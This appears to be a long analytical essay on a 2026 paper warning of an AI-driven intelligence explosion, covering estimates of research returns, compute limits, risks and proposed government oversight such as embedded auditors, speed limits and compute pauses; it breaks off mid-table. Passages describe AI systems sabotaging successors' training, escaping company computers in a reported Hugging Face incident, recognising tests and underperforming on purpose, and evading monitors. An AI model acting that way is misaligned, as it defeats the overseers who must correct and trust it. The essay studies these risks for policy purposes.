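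Ho and Whitfill had serious doubts about their data. They estimated the research effort in each field from its number of published papers, which misses contributions from other fields. Language models, for example, rely on a technique called residual connections, which draws heavily on work in computer vision. If the effort they missed grew more slowly than the effort they counted, the true *r* is higher than their estimate. They also had only an average rate of software progress for each field and had to assume the rate was constant.

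Ho and Whitfill also doubted the equation. Economists developed it for whole economies, in which the number of researchers and their output grow by a few percent a year. It has no limit on how much research can happen at the same time, so it predicts that enough researchers would make enormous progress almost at once. Ho and Whitfill objected that not even an infinite number of brilliant researchers could finish the job in five minutes, because they would have to run experiments and wait for the results. They thought the best way forward was to experiment on research itself, such as by randomly giving researchers different computing budgets to see how much each group discovers.

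Chan and colleagues repeat several of these doubts in their supplement and add that the estimates may be too high because computing power and software improved together in the past. Some software improvements help much more at large scale, including the *transformer*, the design behind modern language models. In a study that Tadepalli draws on, Hans Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only about a 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale. If companies could no longer add computing power, software might improve much more slowly than it has in the past.

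Other gaps in the data could make estimates of *r* too low. Most exclude gains from improving a model after its main training or giving it better tools. A more capable AI might also be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

Chan and colleagues say the evidence suggests that diminishing returns would not prevent an intelligence explosion, though they warn that the data are limited and the models simplified. Their conclusion fairly reflects the central estimates, but those estimates are too weak to treat 17 months as a forecast.

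### Computing power and data

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Millions of automated researchers would be of limited use if most of them were waiting to run experiments.

Ho and Whitfill tried to allow for this. Judging from how companies divide their research spending, they guessed that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of the research input and labour for one-third. In a simple model where labour grows but computing power doesn't, this cuts the returns by two-thirds, which would put all their estimates of *r* below 1. Chan and colleagues use the estimates without this adjustment because their calculation ignores shortages of computing power and data "for simplicity". They discuss those shortages separately in the main text.

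The outcome depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Good researchers waste fewer experiments and can learn more from small ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this substitution in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period, so they looked at how far the companies shifted from staff to computing in response.

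They estimated the *elasticity of substitution* between labour and computing power in two ways and got opposite answers. The elasticity is above 1 if one input can readily replace the other and zero if it can't replace it at all. When they counted computing power directly, the elasticity was 2.58, so labour could replace it easily. But experiments may have to grow along with the largest models, because a method that works on a small model can fail on a big one. When they instead counted how many near-full-size experiments a company could afford, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

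In the second case, an explosion could happen only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since human researchers could then set off an explosion without any help from AI. More efficient algorithms wouldn't remove the bottleneck by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for full training runs by the same proportion. Automated researchers would need to get better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments.

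The data can't show which answer is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and had to estimate some of the salaries. They also assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second analysis, this implies that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the result "could be badly wrong". Chan and colleagues therefore call the evidence on computing power mixed. Frontier AI companies know how much they spend on experiments of each size, so they could probably settle much of the question.

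Data could run short too. After 2028, the supply of text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress, and people may struggle to write useful examples for systems that are better than they are. In programming and mathematics, companies have got around this by letting models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. The same approach suits much of AI research, where an agent can change some code and see whether a model trains faster. It would work less well in biology, where experiments are slow and expensive and give noisy results. AI might therefore improve explosively at AI research and much more slowly at medicine.

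### Tasks that AI can't do yet

By Amdahl's law, research could go ten times as fast only if people were left with a tenth of the work or less.

Chan and colleagues answer that people's share could shrink quickly enough. They cite an economic model by Davidson, Korinek and two colleagues, in which automating new tasks fast enough makes up for the slowdown from tasks not yet automated. Davidson and Korinek also co-wrote the September paper, so they are citing their own work. The model shows only that this is possible in principle. Chan and colleagues concede that nobody has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress.

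The direct evidence is limited and mixed. An automated system came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. Workshops can have lower standards than the main conference, and one accepted paper doesn't show how often the system does good work.

The "shadow evaluations" gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers, whose authors rejected what the agents wrote. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that the agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. A companion post, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, describes how they failed. The agents had some ideas that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious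 aims within a day. When their own automated reviews found problems, they added caveats to the paper and continued in the same direction. Both runs ended with more than half of the API budget unspent.

These are failures of judgement, and judgement also remained mostly human work at Anthropic and OpenAI. But the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Several team members were already known for doubting forecasts of explosive progress, which they acknowledge could have influenced the study. The tests also predate GPT-6 Astra. According to R&D World, the team used Claude Opus 4.8 and ran a separate check on GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra.

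### Tadepalli's simulations

In an October 2026 paper, Tadepalli tried to combine the limits on automation with the estimates of *r*. He works at GovAI, as Chan does, and thanks Chan and Davidson for comments. He objects that the standard equation treats quantity as a substitute for quality. If the equation were right, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

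He therefore separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from *efficiency*, how much research a given amount of computing power yields on those tasks. An explosion requires both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks sooner, but progress is still limited by how fast people finish theirs. If only capability improves, the same number of automated researchers has to cover more and more tasks.

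Efficiency and capability each have their own version of *r*, and both must be above 1. Tadepalli estimated *r* for efficiency by comparing how quickly AI was getting cheaper to run with how quickly research staff was growing. He got 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, he combined METR's time horizons with data on how long research tasks take people, and got 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

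He then ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn at random from the plausible ranges. An explosion happened in 49% of the runs. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. In 7%, only efficiency improved fast enough, and in the remaining 7%, neither did.

The 49% share depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose, and he says explicitly that it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of runs with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest. He left out the computing power needed for experiments, which could make an explosion much less likely, and the possibility that AI develops better research judgement than any person, which could make it more likely. The simulations are most useful for showing that the next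 thing to measure is how quickly AI is getting cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance.

### Training runs and other slow steps

Some research takes time no matter how many researchers work on it. Training a frontier model can take three months or more, and the next model can't build on the results until that training is finished.

The 17-month calculation does not account for this. Every doubling of software quality in the calculation from the third onwards takes less than three months, and the ninth takes about two weeks, so several doublings would have to happen during a single training run. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could keep improving a model after its main training instead of starting again, or could make training faster, but they say it is unclear how much either would help.

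Ord examines the mathematics of such delays. In the standard equation, progress heads towards infinity at a definite date whenever *r* is above 1. He proves that this can happen only if what he calls the *generation time*, the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop, shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Suppose AI doubles the speed of computers in two years, then again in one year, then in six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. But if each round takes at least a month, at most 48 fit, and the result is finite however large each improvement is.

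Ord thinks it very unlikely that companies could cut the generation time to nearly zero. He considers it plausible that progress would speed up as AI shortened the loop, continue at a fast but steady rate once the loop could get no shorter, and finally level off. That path would rule out the most extreme predictions, but it could still fit years of progress into months. In his account, the outcome depends on how short the loop can get and how much each round adds.

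### How close the threshold was

Chan and colleagues, including Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz, write that the productivity gains from automation "have not yet reached the threshold needed to trigger an intelligence explosion". They add that the gains from newer systems are probably approaching it.

The source for both statements is *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by nine economists. They studied a lower threshold, the point at which AI progress would keep accelerating even if companies added no more people or computing power. A software-driven intelligence explosion would have to pass this point, but passing it wouldn't guarantee one, because the acceleration might be slow or end soon.

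Two of the nine economists work at METR. In a July note on the paper (METR, 2026), they describe their estimates as "very loose and meant to be a first draft". They are least certain about how much a more capable AI speeds up the discovery of better algorithms, the most important link in the loop. They list several reasons why an acceleration might stop early but find none of the evidence overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid one. AI companies seemed to be moving towards the threshold, since automation was increasing, but nobody outside them could tell how far away it was.

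### The three risks

An intelligence explosion could bring medical cures and new manufacturing methods years or decades sooner. It could also greatly increase the dangers of advanced AI, which Chan and colleagues group into three risks.

One concern is that AI would improve faster than society could adapt. Attackers and defenders in computer security might both speed up, because most of their work is digital. Biology is more lopsided because, although AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and inject it into each person. A model that can help make biological weapons might also arrive before anyone has built good safeguards against misuse. Ord adds that each new model would be a bigger jump from the last, so people would lose the chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems.

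Another risk is loss of control. As people do less of the research, they have fewer opportunities to notice problems and may lose the expertise to fix them. Companies could use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, but nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. A system with the wrong goals might sabotage the training of its successors so that they share those goals. It might also escape from the company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face incident. Chan and colleagues write that, at the extreme, humanity could be marginalised or become extinct.

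The last risk is that the usual checks on power would stop working. Courts, legislatures, rival companies and rival countries can restrain each other only while none of them can vastly outthink the rest. A country with a small lead in military research might turn it into a decisive one, and its rivals might attack first to prevent that. Someone with secret access to the best systems could use them to manipulate key officials. In the longer run, if a government had automated its main functions, seizing power would require the cooperation of fewer people.

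Chan and colleagues also give reasons why things might go better. AI could become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it surpassed humans in general, which would leave more time to respond. New technologies would still need experiments, supply chains and regulatory approval. AI could also speed up safety research. If many groups had similar systems, none could dominate the others.

But an intelligence explosion would undermine some of these safeguards. In May 2026 the best freely available models were about four months behind the best private ones. If progress became ten times as fast, a four-month lag would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace. Mathematics and hacking are also not very reassuring examples of narrow ability, because a system that was superhuman only at hacking could do a great deal of harm.

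### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put much more weight on what slows change outside AI companies. Their essay, published on 10 November to announce a new research organisation, isn't a direct reply to the September paper. They accept that AI will transform society and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than the speed of AI progress will.

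Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. Some people predict that superintelligence will rapidly cure almost every disease. Sceptics reply that clinical trials, which take years, are a bigger obstacle than discovering drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree, but think the sceptics should also ask whether computer simulations could replace some tests and how regulators might work differently.

They also criticise people who want to keep society safe mainly by slowing AI down. They think these people make the same mistake as many AI executives, which is to assume that a powerful enough AI would overcome all other obstacles. They want a wide range of defences and consider *resilience*, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected. The criticism applies only partly to Chan and colleagues, because one of their three priorities is helping society adapt, and they also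 mention experiments and regulation as obstacles.

The argument works best against the idea that an intelligence explosion would transform the economy overnight, but it is a weaker answer to the three risks. Slow institutions delay vaccines more than viruses, so they can make the first risk worse. They matter even less for loss of control. OpenAI's agents didn't need any institution to adopt them before they broke into Hugging Face. Similarly, a government or company wouldn't need anyone else to adopt its secret system before using it against rivals' computers.

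Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that the acceleration is as close as many forecasts suggest. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones, and most tests of progress towards recursive self-improvement use tasks with easily checked answers. If they are right, Chan and colleagues may be extrapolating from the wrong tasks when they suggest that AI could complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their open-ended tests regularly with newer models, which would show whether the gap is closing.

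## What the paper asks governments to do

Chan and colleagues want governments to work out measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in, because an intelligence explosion would move faster than ordinary lawmaking. They don't ask governments to assume that one is coming soon. Outsiders can't tell how close AI progress is to accelerating by itself, and most of the evidence is inside the companies, so the first priority is for governments to get it.

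The stricter reporting and auditing rules would apply to companies whose AI systems are among the best at AI research or exceed a level of research ability that policymakers would have to choose.

### What companies would report

Companies would send standard reports to governments and outside auditors. Chan and colleagues list what these could cover but say little about how to collect the information. In March, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) proposed 14 measures in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* and discussed how practical and commercially sensitive each one was. The table shows five of the main indicators, drawing on both papers.

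| Indicator | How a company could collect it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research done by AI | Sort samples of work by how much of it AI led, as Anthropic does | Companies may define "led" differently |
| Pace of efficiency gains | Compare the computing power that older and newer models need for the same test score | Larger training runs can cause some of the gain |
| Spending on staff, experiments and AI labour | Take salaries from the accounts and label computing jobs by purpose | Chip prices and big training runs also change the split |
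| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Add a short survey to the sign-off for training runs and deployments | Researchers may play down AI's part to protect their reputations |
| Incidents | Log every known attempt by an AI system to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | The log misses whatever staff and monitors miss |

The spending split may be the most useful of these. It could help settle whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent an intelligence explosion, a question Whitfill and Wu's data could not settle. Suppose a company spent ten times as much on running automated researchers but no more on experiments. The supply of experiments was probably the main constraint if its models then improved no faster, and probably not if they improved much faster.

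This information is also very sensitive, because it would show rivals how much computing power a company has and how well the company uses it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore want governments to develop confidential reporting systems, possibly using industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets but could hide an acceleration that had begun at only one company.

Many of the indicators would show a problem late because they measure automation that has already happened. They could also miss the most important change. A company might automate almost all its research and see little acceleration while people still chose the research direction. Automating that last task would barely change the reported share of research that is automated, but progress could then speed up dramatically.

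Mandatory reports would also change the companies' incentives. A company that publishes its automation figures voluntarily may want to impress investors, but if a high figure can bring government intervention, the company has a reason to report a low one. Auditors would need the raw data to catch underreporting.

### Why existing law mostly misses internal deployment

Kwon and Casper (2026) write in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that, as of January 2026, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act go further than most laws on internal deployment. Both require large developers to send regulators confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

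But neither law requires companies to report the indicators in the table. A company could comply without telling the regulator how much of its research is done by AI. It must review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" in-house, but neither law defines "extensively". Regulators receive summaries without the underlying test data and have no independent way to verify them. The company also decides which changes to a model are big enough to disclose, so it might never disclose a long series of small upgrades.

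Even the quarterly schedule looks slow, because Anthropic would have filed at most two reports during the five months in which the share of its research led by Claude jumped to 26%.

The European Union's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use", which probably includes internal deployment in Europe. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines arguments on both sides of that question. But companies have to provide the detailed reports on a model's abilities and test results only when they place the model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, regulators mainly get a general description of its safety procedures. The Act also exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, though Kwon and Casper think commercial AI development shouldn't qualify.

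A federal bill introduced in September 2025 would let US regulators demand a developer's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). But its ban on deploying models without complying applies only to models that leave the developer's custody. Regulators would also have to know that a powerful internal model existed before they could ask for it.

### Nuclear inspectors and bank examiners

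Because written reports can leave out a lot, Chan and colleagues also suggest that independent bodies test AI systems before internal deployment, or that governments require *embedded auditors*. These are outside assessors who work inside a company with continuing access to its systems and staff. Chan and colleagues point to two American agencies that already do something similar.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. Every plant has at least two. They visit the control room, read the operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and ask employees about safety concerns. The NRC's *§ 50.70 Inspections* (2014) requires plants to give them "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular employees, once they meet the security and safety rules. The plant must provide a private office free of charge,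 and its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived.

At OpenAI or Anthropic, an inspector with similar access could read agents' logs, follow a large training run and sit in when managers decide whether to give a new model wider access. The right to talk to staff would also matter, because Coxon, Hubinger and Wang had to raise their concerns on social media, where they couldn't safely share internal data.

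The nuclear inspectors' influence would be harder to copy. They report problems to the plant and to their own managers, and the NRC can then fine the operator or suspend its licence. AI companies have no comparable licence to lose, although Altman proposed one in 2023. Nuclear inspectors also check plants against detailed federal safety requirements. Few such requirements exist for automated AI research. Without such standards or penalties, an auditor with a desk at OpenAI could have little influence, even with extensive access.

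Bank examiners may therefore be the better model. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, assigns examiners to work full time at the largest ones. According to the OCC's *Large Bank Supervision* (2018), examiners assess how well a bank manages its risks and test its most important controls themselves. When they find a weakness, they get the bank's managers to commit to a plan with deadlines and named staff, and later check that the fix works. The agency can also take enforcement action.

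This approach would suit a company with too many agents to watch individually. An examiner at Anthropic could instruct some agents to attempt sabotage in a safe copy of the research environment, then count how many attempts the monitors caught. Anthropic's published figures on oversight did not include this detection rate. But full bank reviews usually happen every 12 to 18 months, according to the OCC's *Examinations Overview*. That would be much too infrequent for a company that replaces its best model several times a year.

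The NRC and the OCC both worry about inspectors getting too close to the people they inspect. NRC inspectors can stay at one plant for no more than seven years, and the agency discourages them from socialising with the plant's employees. The OCC periodically moves the examiner in charge of each large bank. American Banker's *Examiners in residence should be pulled out of megabanks* reported that a team of international regulators nevertheless advised the OCC to take its resident examiners out of the biggest banks, so the model that Chan and colleagues recommend has critics among regulators.

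### Safety conditions, pauses and isolation

Auditors could tell a government that research was accelerating, but the government would still need a way to respond. Chan and colleagues suggest allowing development or deployment to continue only if safety measures are adequate, such as reliable monitoring of automated research. For example, Anthropic might have to show that outside testers couldn't get past its monitors before it let a new Claude model run experiments. If it failed, its researchers would have to keep using the old model. Much would depend on who decided what was "adequate". Pachocki wants binding standards of this kind, but Selsam's warning about models that recognise tests applies to these standards too.

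The paper also proposes that governments work with AI companies and data-centre operators to set up options for pausing particular computing jobs. In their summary for GovAI, Chan and colleagues describe this as the option to shut down high-stakes experiments. In principle, an operator could stop OpenAI's automated training experiments while ChatGPT kept running. But the operator would need to tell the two apart, and the company could move the freed chips to other research, as happened in August when most of the computing power freed from Astra went to OpenAI's other models. A pause order would have to specify what the company could do with the idle chips.

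Some tests and uses of automated researchers might also have to take place on isolated networks, including *air-gapped* ones, which have no connection to the internet or other outside networks. This would make it harder for agents to escape or for anyone to steal a model's weights. Researchers would have to copy in the software and papers the agents needed, which would slow the work. Isolation also wouldn't stop an agent from sabotaging research inside the network.

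Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare ways of checking compliance with agreements between companies or countries to slow down. Counting chips would not be enough by itself, because a software-driven intelligence explosion could happen on chips a company already owns. Inspectors would need some evidence of what the chips were doing, without learning the company's secrets.

Other proposals would use prizes, tax breaks or computing power to encourage safety research and useful applications, such as treatments for neglected diseases. Chan and colleagues also want countries to share information about incidents, run war games, and clarify whether and how they would deter others from scaling up automated research. Otherwise, a government that misread a rival's intentions might attack a data centre or threaten to.

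### An example of a speed limit

The speed limit on capabilities is the most unusual proposal, and Chan and colleagues give no formula for it. METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, could supply one. Suppose a government adopted this rule:

*No company may use a model internally if its time horizon is more than four times that of the company's best model six months earlier.*

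Chan and colleagues estimate that the time horizon has recently doubled about every three months, which is a little faster than Anthropic's figure. At that pace it would grow fourfold in six months, so a company could continue without exceeding the limit. If progress became ten times as fast, the time horizon would double about every nine days. The company would reach the limit after 18 days and then have to wait more than five months.

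The rule is attractive because it would take effect only if progress accelerated, but measurement would be a problem almost immediately. METR could hardly measure beyond Mythos Preview's 16 hours, and a fourfold limit would require it to measure up to 64. New tasks of that length would be expensive to write and test on people, and a fast-improving model might soon become too capable for those tasks to measure.

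Companies could also influence the result. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that scores depend on the tools and instructions that testers give a model. A company close to the limit could test its model with poor tools, then give it better ones for real research. The model might also recognise the test and do badly on purpose. Because the rule restricts use, it would take effect only after the company had trained the model, when someone could already steal it.

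A government could instead limit how quickly the computing power needed to reach a given test score is allowed to fall. If that requirement halves every 4.5 months, as in the 17-month calculation, a limit set at today's pace would let it fall by a factor of about 2.5 in six months. This approach would not require ever-harder tests, but it would not measure how capable the best model has become.

The measured size of an improvement also depends on the size of the training run. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. The same invention could therefore fall within the limit or exceed it, depending on the size of run the regulator chose for the test.

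Some speed limits could still be useful despite these problems. A regulator could combine several measures and let auditors investigate when the results conflicted. But that would rely on the auditors' judgement, and companies would find it harder to predict what the rule allowed.

### The 2025 thresholds

Clymer, Duan and colleagues had already tried to define when automated research should require stronger safeguards in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), which drew on a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries. Mindermann co-wrote both that paper and the September one, and Chan attended the workshop, according to the 2025 acknowledgements. Unlike the September paper, the 2025 paper has authors at Chinese institutions, including Fudan and Tsinghua universities.

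Clymer and colleagues define two thresholds:

- **Most research is automated.** A company reaches this point when giving up AI agents would cost it more productivity than laying off half its software engineers and researchers.
- **AI can dramatically accelerate dangerous capabilities.** AI agents could rapidly improve themselves or other systems, for instance within a year, until those systems could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They would need only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training.

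Anthropic may have been near the first threshold by October 2026. If AI accounted for about 80% of a doubling in pace, as METR guessed, giving up AI would have slowed Anthropic by roughly 40%. Laying off half the staff might have slowed it about as much. If staff were right that AI quadrupled their output, the company had passed the threshold well before then. Reasonable people could disagree by months about when a company crossed it, which would be a serious weakness in a law.

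Clymer and colleagues avoid this problem by calling the thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". They propose no specific measurement for the second threshold. Before most research is automated, they want developers to understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested, and to have tools that detect agents misusing computing power. Before the second threshold, they want developers to be ready to tell their home governments quickly about catastrophic risks and to protect their software from theft, including theft by their own AI systems.

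Chan and colleagues ask more of governments in the September paper than Clymer and colleagues did in 2025. Clymer's group wanted companies to disclose a catastrophic risk once it emerges or grows, while Chan's group wants regular data that might reveal the risk earlier. The 2025 recommendations also don't limit the pace of progress. They are stricter on security, though, and call for defences that can stop very well-resourced attackers. Clymer and colleagues thought such defences would take years to build, so a government that waited for clear evidence of an acceleration would probably be too late.

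### Emergencies and misuse of power

The third priority, preparing society, reflects the same concern about time. Chan and colleagues recommend emergency plans for mass job losses, international crises and loss of control. To handle a loss of control, a government would need to know whom to call at each company and data centre, and who could legally order a shutdown. They also suggest that governments fund medical defences against AI-designed diseases and carefully use AI themselves so that officials can respond faster.

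Another proposal is to require AI systems to follow the law. Winter and three co-authors had already argued for this in a 2025 law review article. The requirement would matter most if a government came to depend on AI for work officials now do. An official can refuse an illegal order, but an obedient AI system would carry it out. A law-following system would refuse, even if the order came from the head of government.

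This would be difficult to put into practice. The developer would have to decide what the system should do when officials and courts disagree about the law, and training might fail in unfamiliar situations. Kwon and Casper report that developers often use "helpful-only" models internally, which they design to comply with any request. A rule that covered only products would leave out these models, which would probably be the most useful to an executive trying to gain power illegally.

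Chan and colleagues also want governments to publish information about the AI systems they use, and to buy AI tools that strengthen checks between branches of government. Citizens and civil society would get timely access to AI systems that could help them detect, document and contest unlawful uses. A court or newspaper might need a model nearly as good as the government's to find a problem hidden in millions of automated decisions. That need conflicts with the proposals for isolation and slower deployment, which would make the strongest models the hardest for outsiders to use. Supervised access for courts and legislators might be a compromise, but it would leave out most citizens.

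### How far the measures would bind the industry authors' employers

The grades in this table are rough, because Chan and colleagues leave most of the details to policymakers. Microsoft's position is the least certain, since the company might not meet the threshold for the strictest rules.

| Measure | OpenAI and Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reports | Light: they already collect much of the data | Light, if covered |
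| Embedded auditors | Moderate: outsiders would see secrets but could not stop work by themselves | Moderate, if covered |
| Safety conditions | Heavy: a failed test could block a new model | Heavy, if covered |
| Speed limit | Light at today's pace, very heavy in an acceleration | Light unless its models improve rapidly |
| Pauses of computing jobs | Heavy while they last | Moderate: its data centres might have to carry them out |
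| Isolated environments | Moderate: research would be slower and more expensive | Moderate, if covered |
| International agreements | Potentially very heavy | Potentially heavy |
| Prizes and tax breaks | None: they could benefit | None: it could benefit |
| Emergency plans | Light | Light |
| AI that follows the law | Moderate, and heavier if it covers internal models | Moderate |
| Access for citizens and courts | Light to moderate, depending on which models they must share | Light to moderate |

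OpenAI and Anthropic could accept reports and emergency plans without changing their research much. But safety conditions and speed limits could stop them from using their best models to build better ones, which is the work Pachocki directs.

Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could also let a government slow research everywhere except at a company it favoured. An agency could approve one company's safety measures in a week and take six months over a rival's, or it could pause only the rival's experiments. The speed limit above could favour the leading company even if applied neutrally, because it compares each company with its own past. A company that was far behind couldn't catch up quickly, even by copying methods the leader already used.

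A fixed rule would give officials less room for favouritism than one they could adjust at will, but it would be harder to correct when the tests stopped working. Chan and colleagues tell policymakers to weigh abuses such as favouritism, and the downside of delaying AI's benefits, against the risks of an unchecked intelligence explosion. They don't say which safeguards would be enough.

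## Whether the industry authors' names make the warning more credible

Few of the officials Chan and colleagues want to persuade could check the paper's equations, so many will judge the warning partly by who signed it. Reporters also put the names near the top. Olson mentioned OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft in his first sentence, and a South Korean report, 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*, picked out Pachocki, Clark and Song. The names brought the paper attention, but that attention isn't a reason to believe its warning.

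There are better reasons to give the names weight. Pachocki and Clark have seen evidence that outsiders haven't. Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz asked governments to consider measures that could restrict their own employers, which looks like a *statement against interest*, one that would harm the speaker's own interests. Pachocki directs the kind of research he is warning about, so he understands it and has some power to change it. People from rival companies also agreed with each other and with academics who don't work for any of those companies.

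### What the insiders know

The paper's figures on automation at Anthropic and OpenAI come from material the companies had already published, so anyone could have cited them. But Pachocki's signature is some indirect evidence that those figures aren't badly misleading. If OpenAI's unreleased models had stopped improving, he would have known, and he probably wouldn't have signed a paper that takes rapid automation so seriously.

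Pachocki's essay citing OpenAI's internal results is stronger evidence of what he believes than the September paper is, because the essay gives only his own view. The paper's 22 authors had to agree on every claim, and they settled on a more cautious one.

Outsiders can't inspect those internal results. 底线思维, the Chinese commentary account that attacked Pachocki's essay, pointed out that OpenAI hid its models' written reasoning from users when it released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Pachocki said OpenAI wanted to keep the pressure of supervision from distorting the reasoning. But 底线思维 argued that when only one company can check a claim about risk, everyone else can only choose whether to believe it. That is a fair objection to relying on Pachocki's word, and also a good argument for the reporting and auditing that he and his co-authors want.

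정 reports that Song, speaking from inside the industry, told the Wall Street Journal that people now need AI to monitor the work of AI agents because human ability alone isn't enough. Anthropic's published figures on its monitors are consistent with her claim, but Song gave no details about Meta.

### Why statements against interest persuade

Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) tested the idea in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*. Participants read an interview in which a convicted criminal or a prosecutor argued that the justice system should have more power or less. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for less power, which would have helped people like him, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for more.

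Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) studied the reasoning behind this effect in *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change*. Participants first learned something about a politician's background or audience that led them to expect him to favour either the environment or business. They then read his speech in favour of protecting the environment. The speech was more persuasive when it contradicted their expectations. In that case, participants saw him as less biased and seem to have concluded that he held his position because of the facts.

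Eagly and colleagues distinguished two reasons for distrusting a speaker. A speaker with a *knowledge bias* has a skewed picture of the facts because of his background, while one with a *reporting bias* knows the facts but tells his audience something more convenient. Pachocki could have either, since he works among people who expect very powerful AI and his company benefits if investors expect it too. Even if he is completely honest, he could still have a knowledge bias.

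These experiments measured what people find persuasive, not whether the speaker was right. The researchers also made each speaker's interests obvious, whereas critics and defenders disagree about the interests of AI executives.

The difficulty is partly that the warning combines two claims. It is flattering for an AI company's chief scientist to say that AI may soon become extraordinarily powerful, and much less flattering to say that the companies can't yet control what they are building and need outside supervision.

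American courts usually exclude statements made outside court, but they admit a statement so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would make it only if it were true. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court limited this exception to the parts of a confession that damage the speaker. If a suspect admits his own role and also blames someone else, the exception covers only the admission. By the same reasoning, the industry authors' names should count for more where the paper says nobody knows how to monitor automated research reliably than where it says progress could become ten times as fast.

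### What signing cost them

Economists would ask how hard it would be to send the same message if it were false. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) uses the example of an employer who can't see how able an applicant is. A degree can reveal ability even if the course taught nothing useful, but only if less able people find it harder to get one.

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel found that *cheap talk*, messages the speaker loses nothing by sending, can still be informative if the speaker and the listener want roughly the same thing. As their interests diverge, the messages become vaguer and eventually carry no information.

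The industry authors took only a small risk by signing the September paper. They committed their employers to nothing, but legislators can quote the paper against them.

The companies faced larger costs for their own statements that month. Martin noted in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars. Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale. A long delay would be a costly signal in Spence's sense, since a company that privately thought the danger was exaggerated would be less willing to wait. But the signal would come from Altman, who isn't an author of the paper, and he could also have had other reasons to delay.

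### A worked example

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs on new evidence, shows why the authors' motives matter so much. The numbers here are invented.

Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the evidence inside the companies is alarming. If it is, an insider has a 50% chance of signing the paper. If it isn't, he has a 10% chance of signing anyway, perhaps because he is naturally cautious.

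In 100 such situations, the evidence would be alarming in 20, and the insider would sign in 10 of those. He would also sign in 8 of the 80 where it isn't alarming. That makes 18 signatures, 10 of them backed by alarming evidence. A reader who sees his signature should therefore raise the probability that the evidence is alarming from 20% to 10/18, or about 56%.

If the insider has other motives for signing, such as promoting his company, he might have a 40% chance of signing even when the evidence isn't alarming. He would then sign in 32 of the 80 unalarming situations. Only 10 of his 42 signatures would come from alarming situations, so the reader's belief that the evidence is alarming should rise only to about 24%.

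| Chance of signing if the evidence isn't alarming | Reader's belief after he signs |
|---|---|
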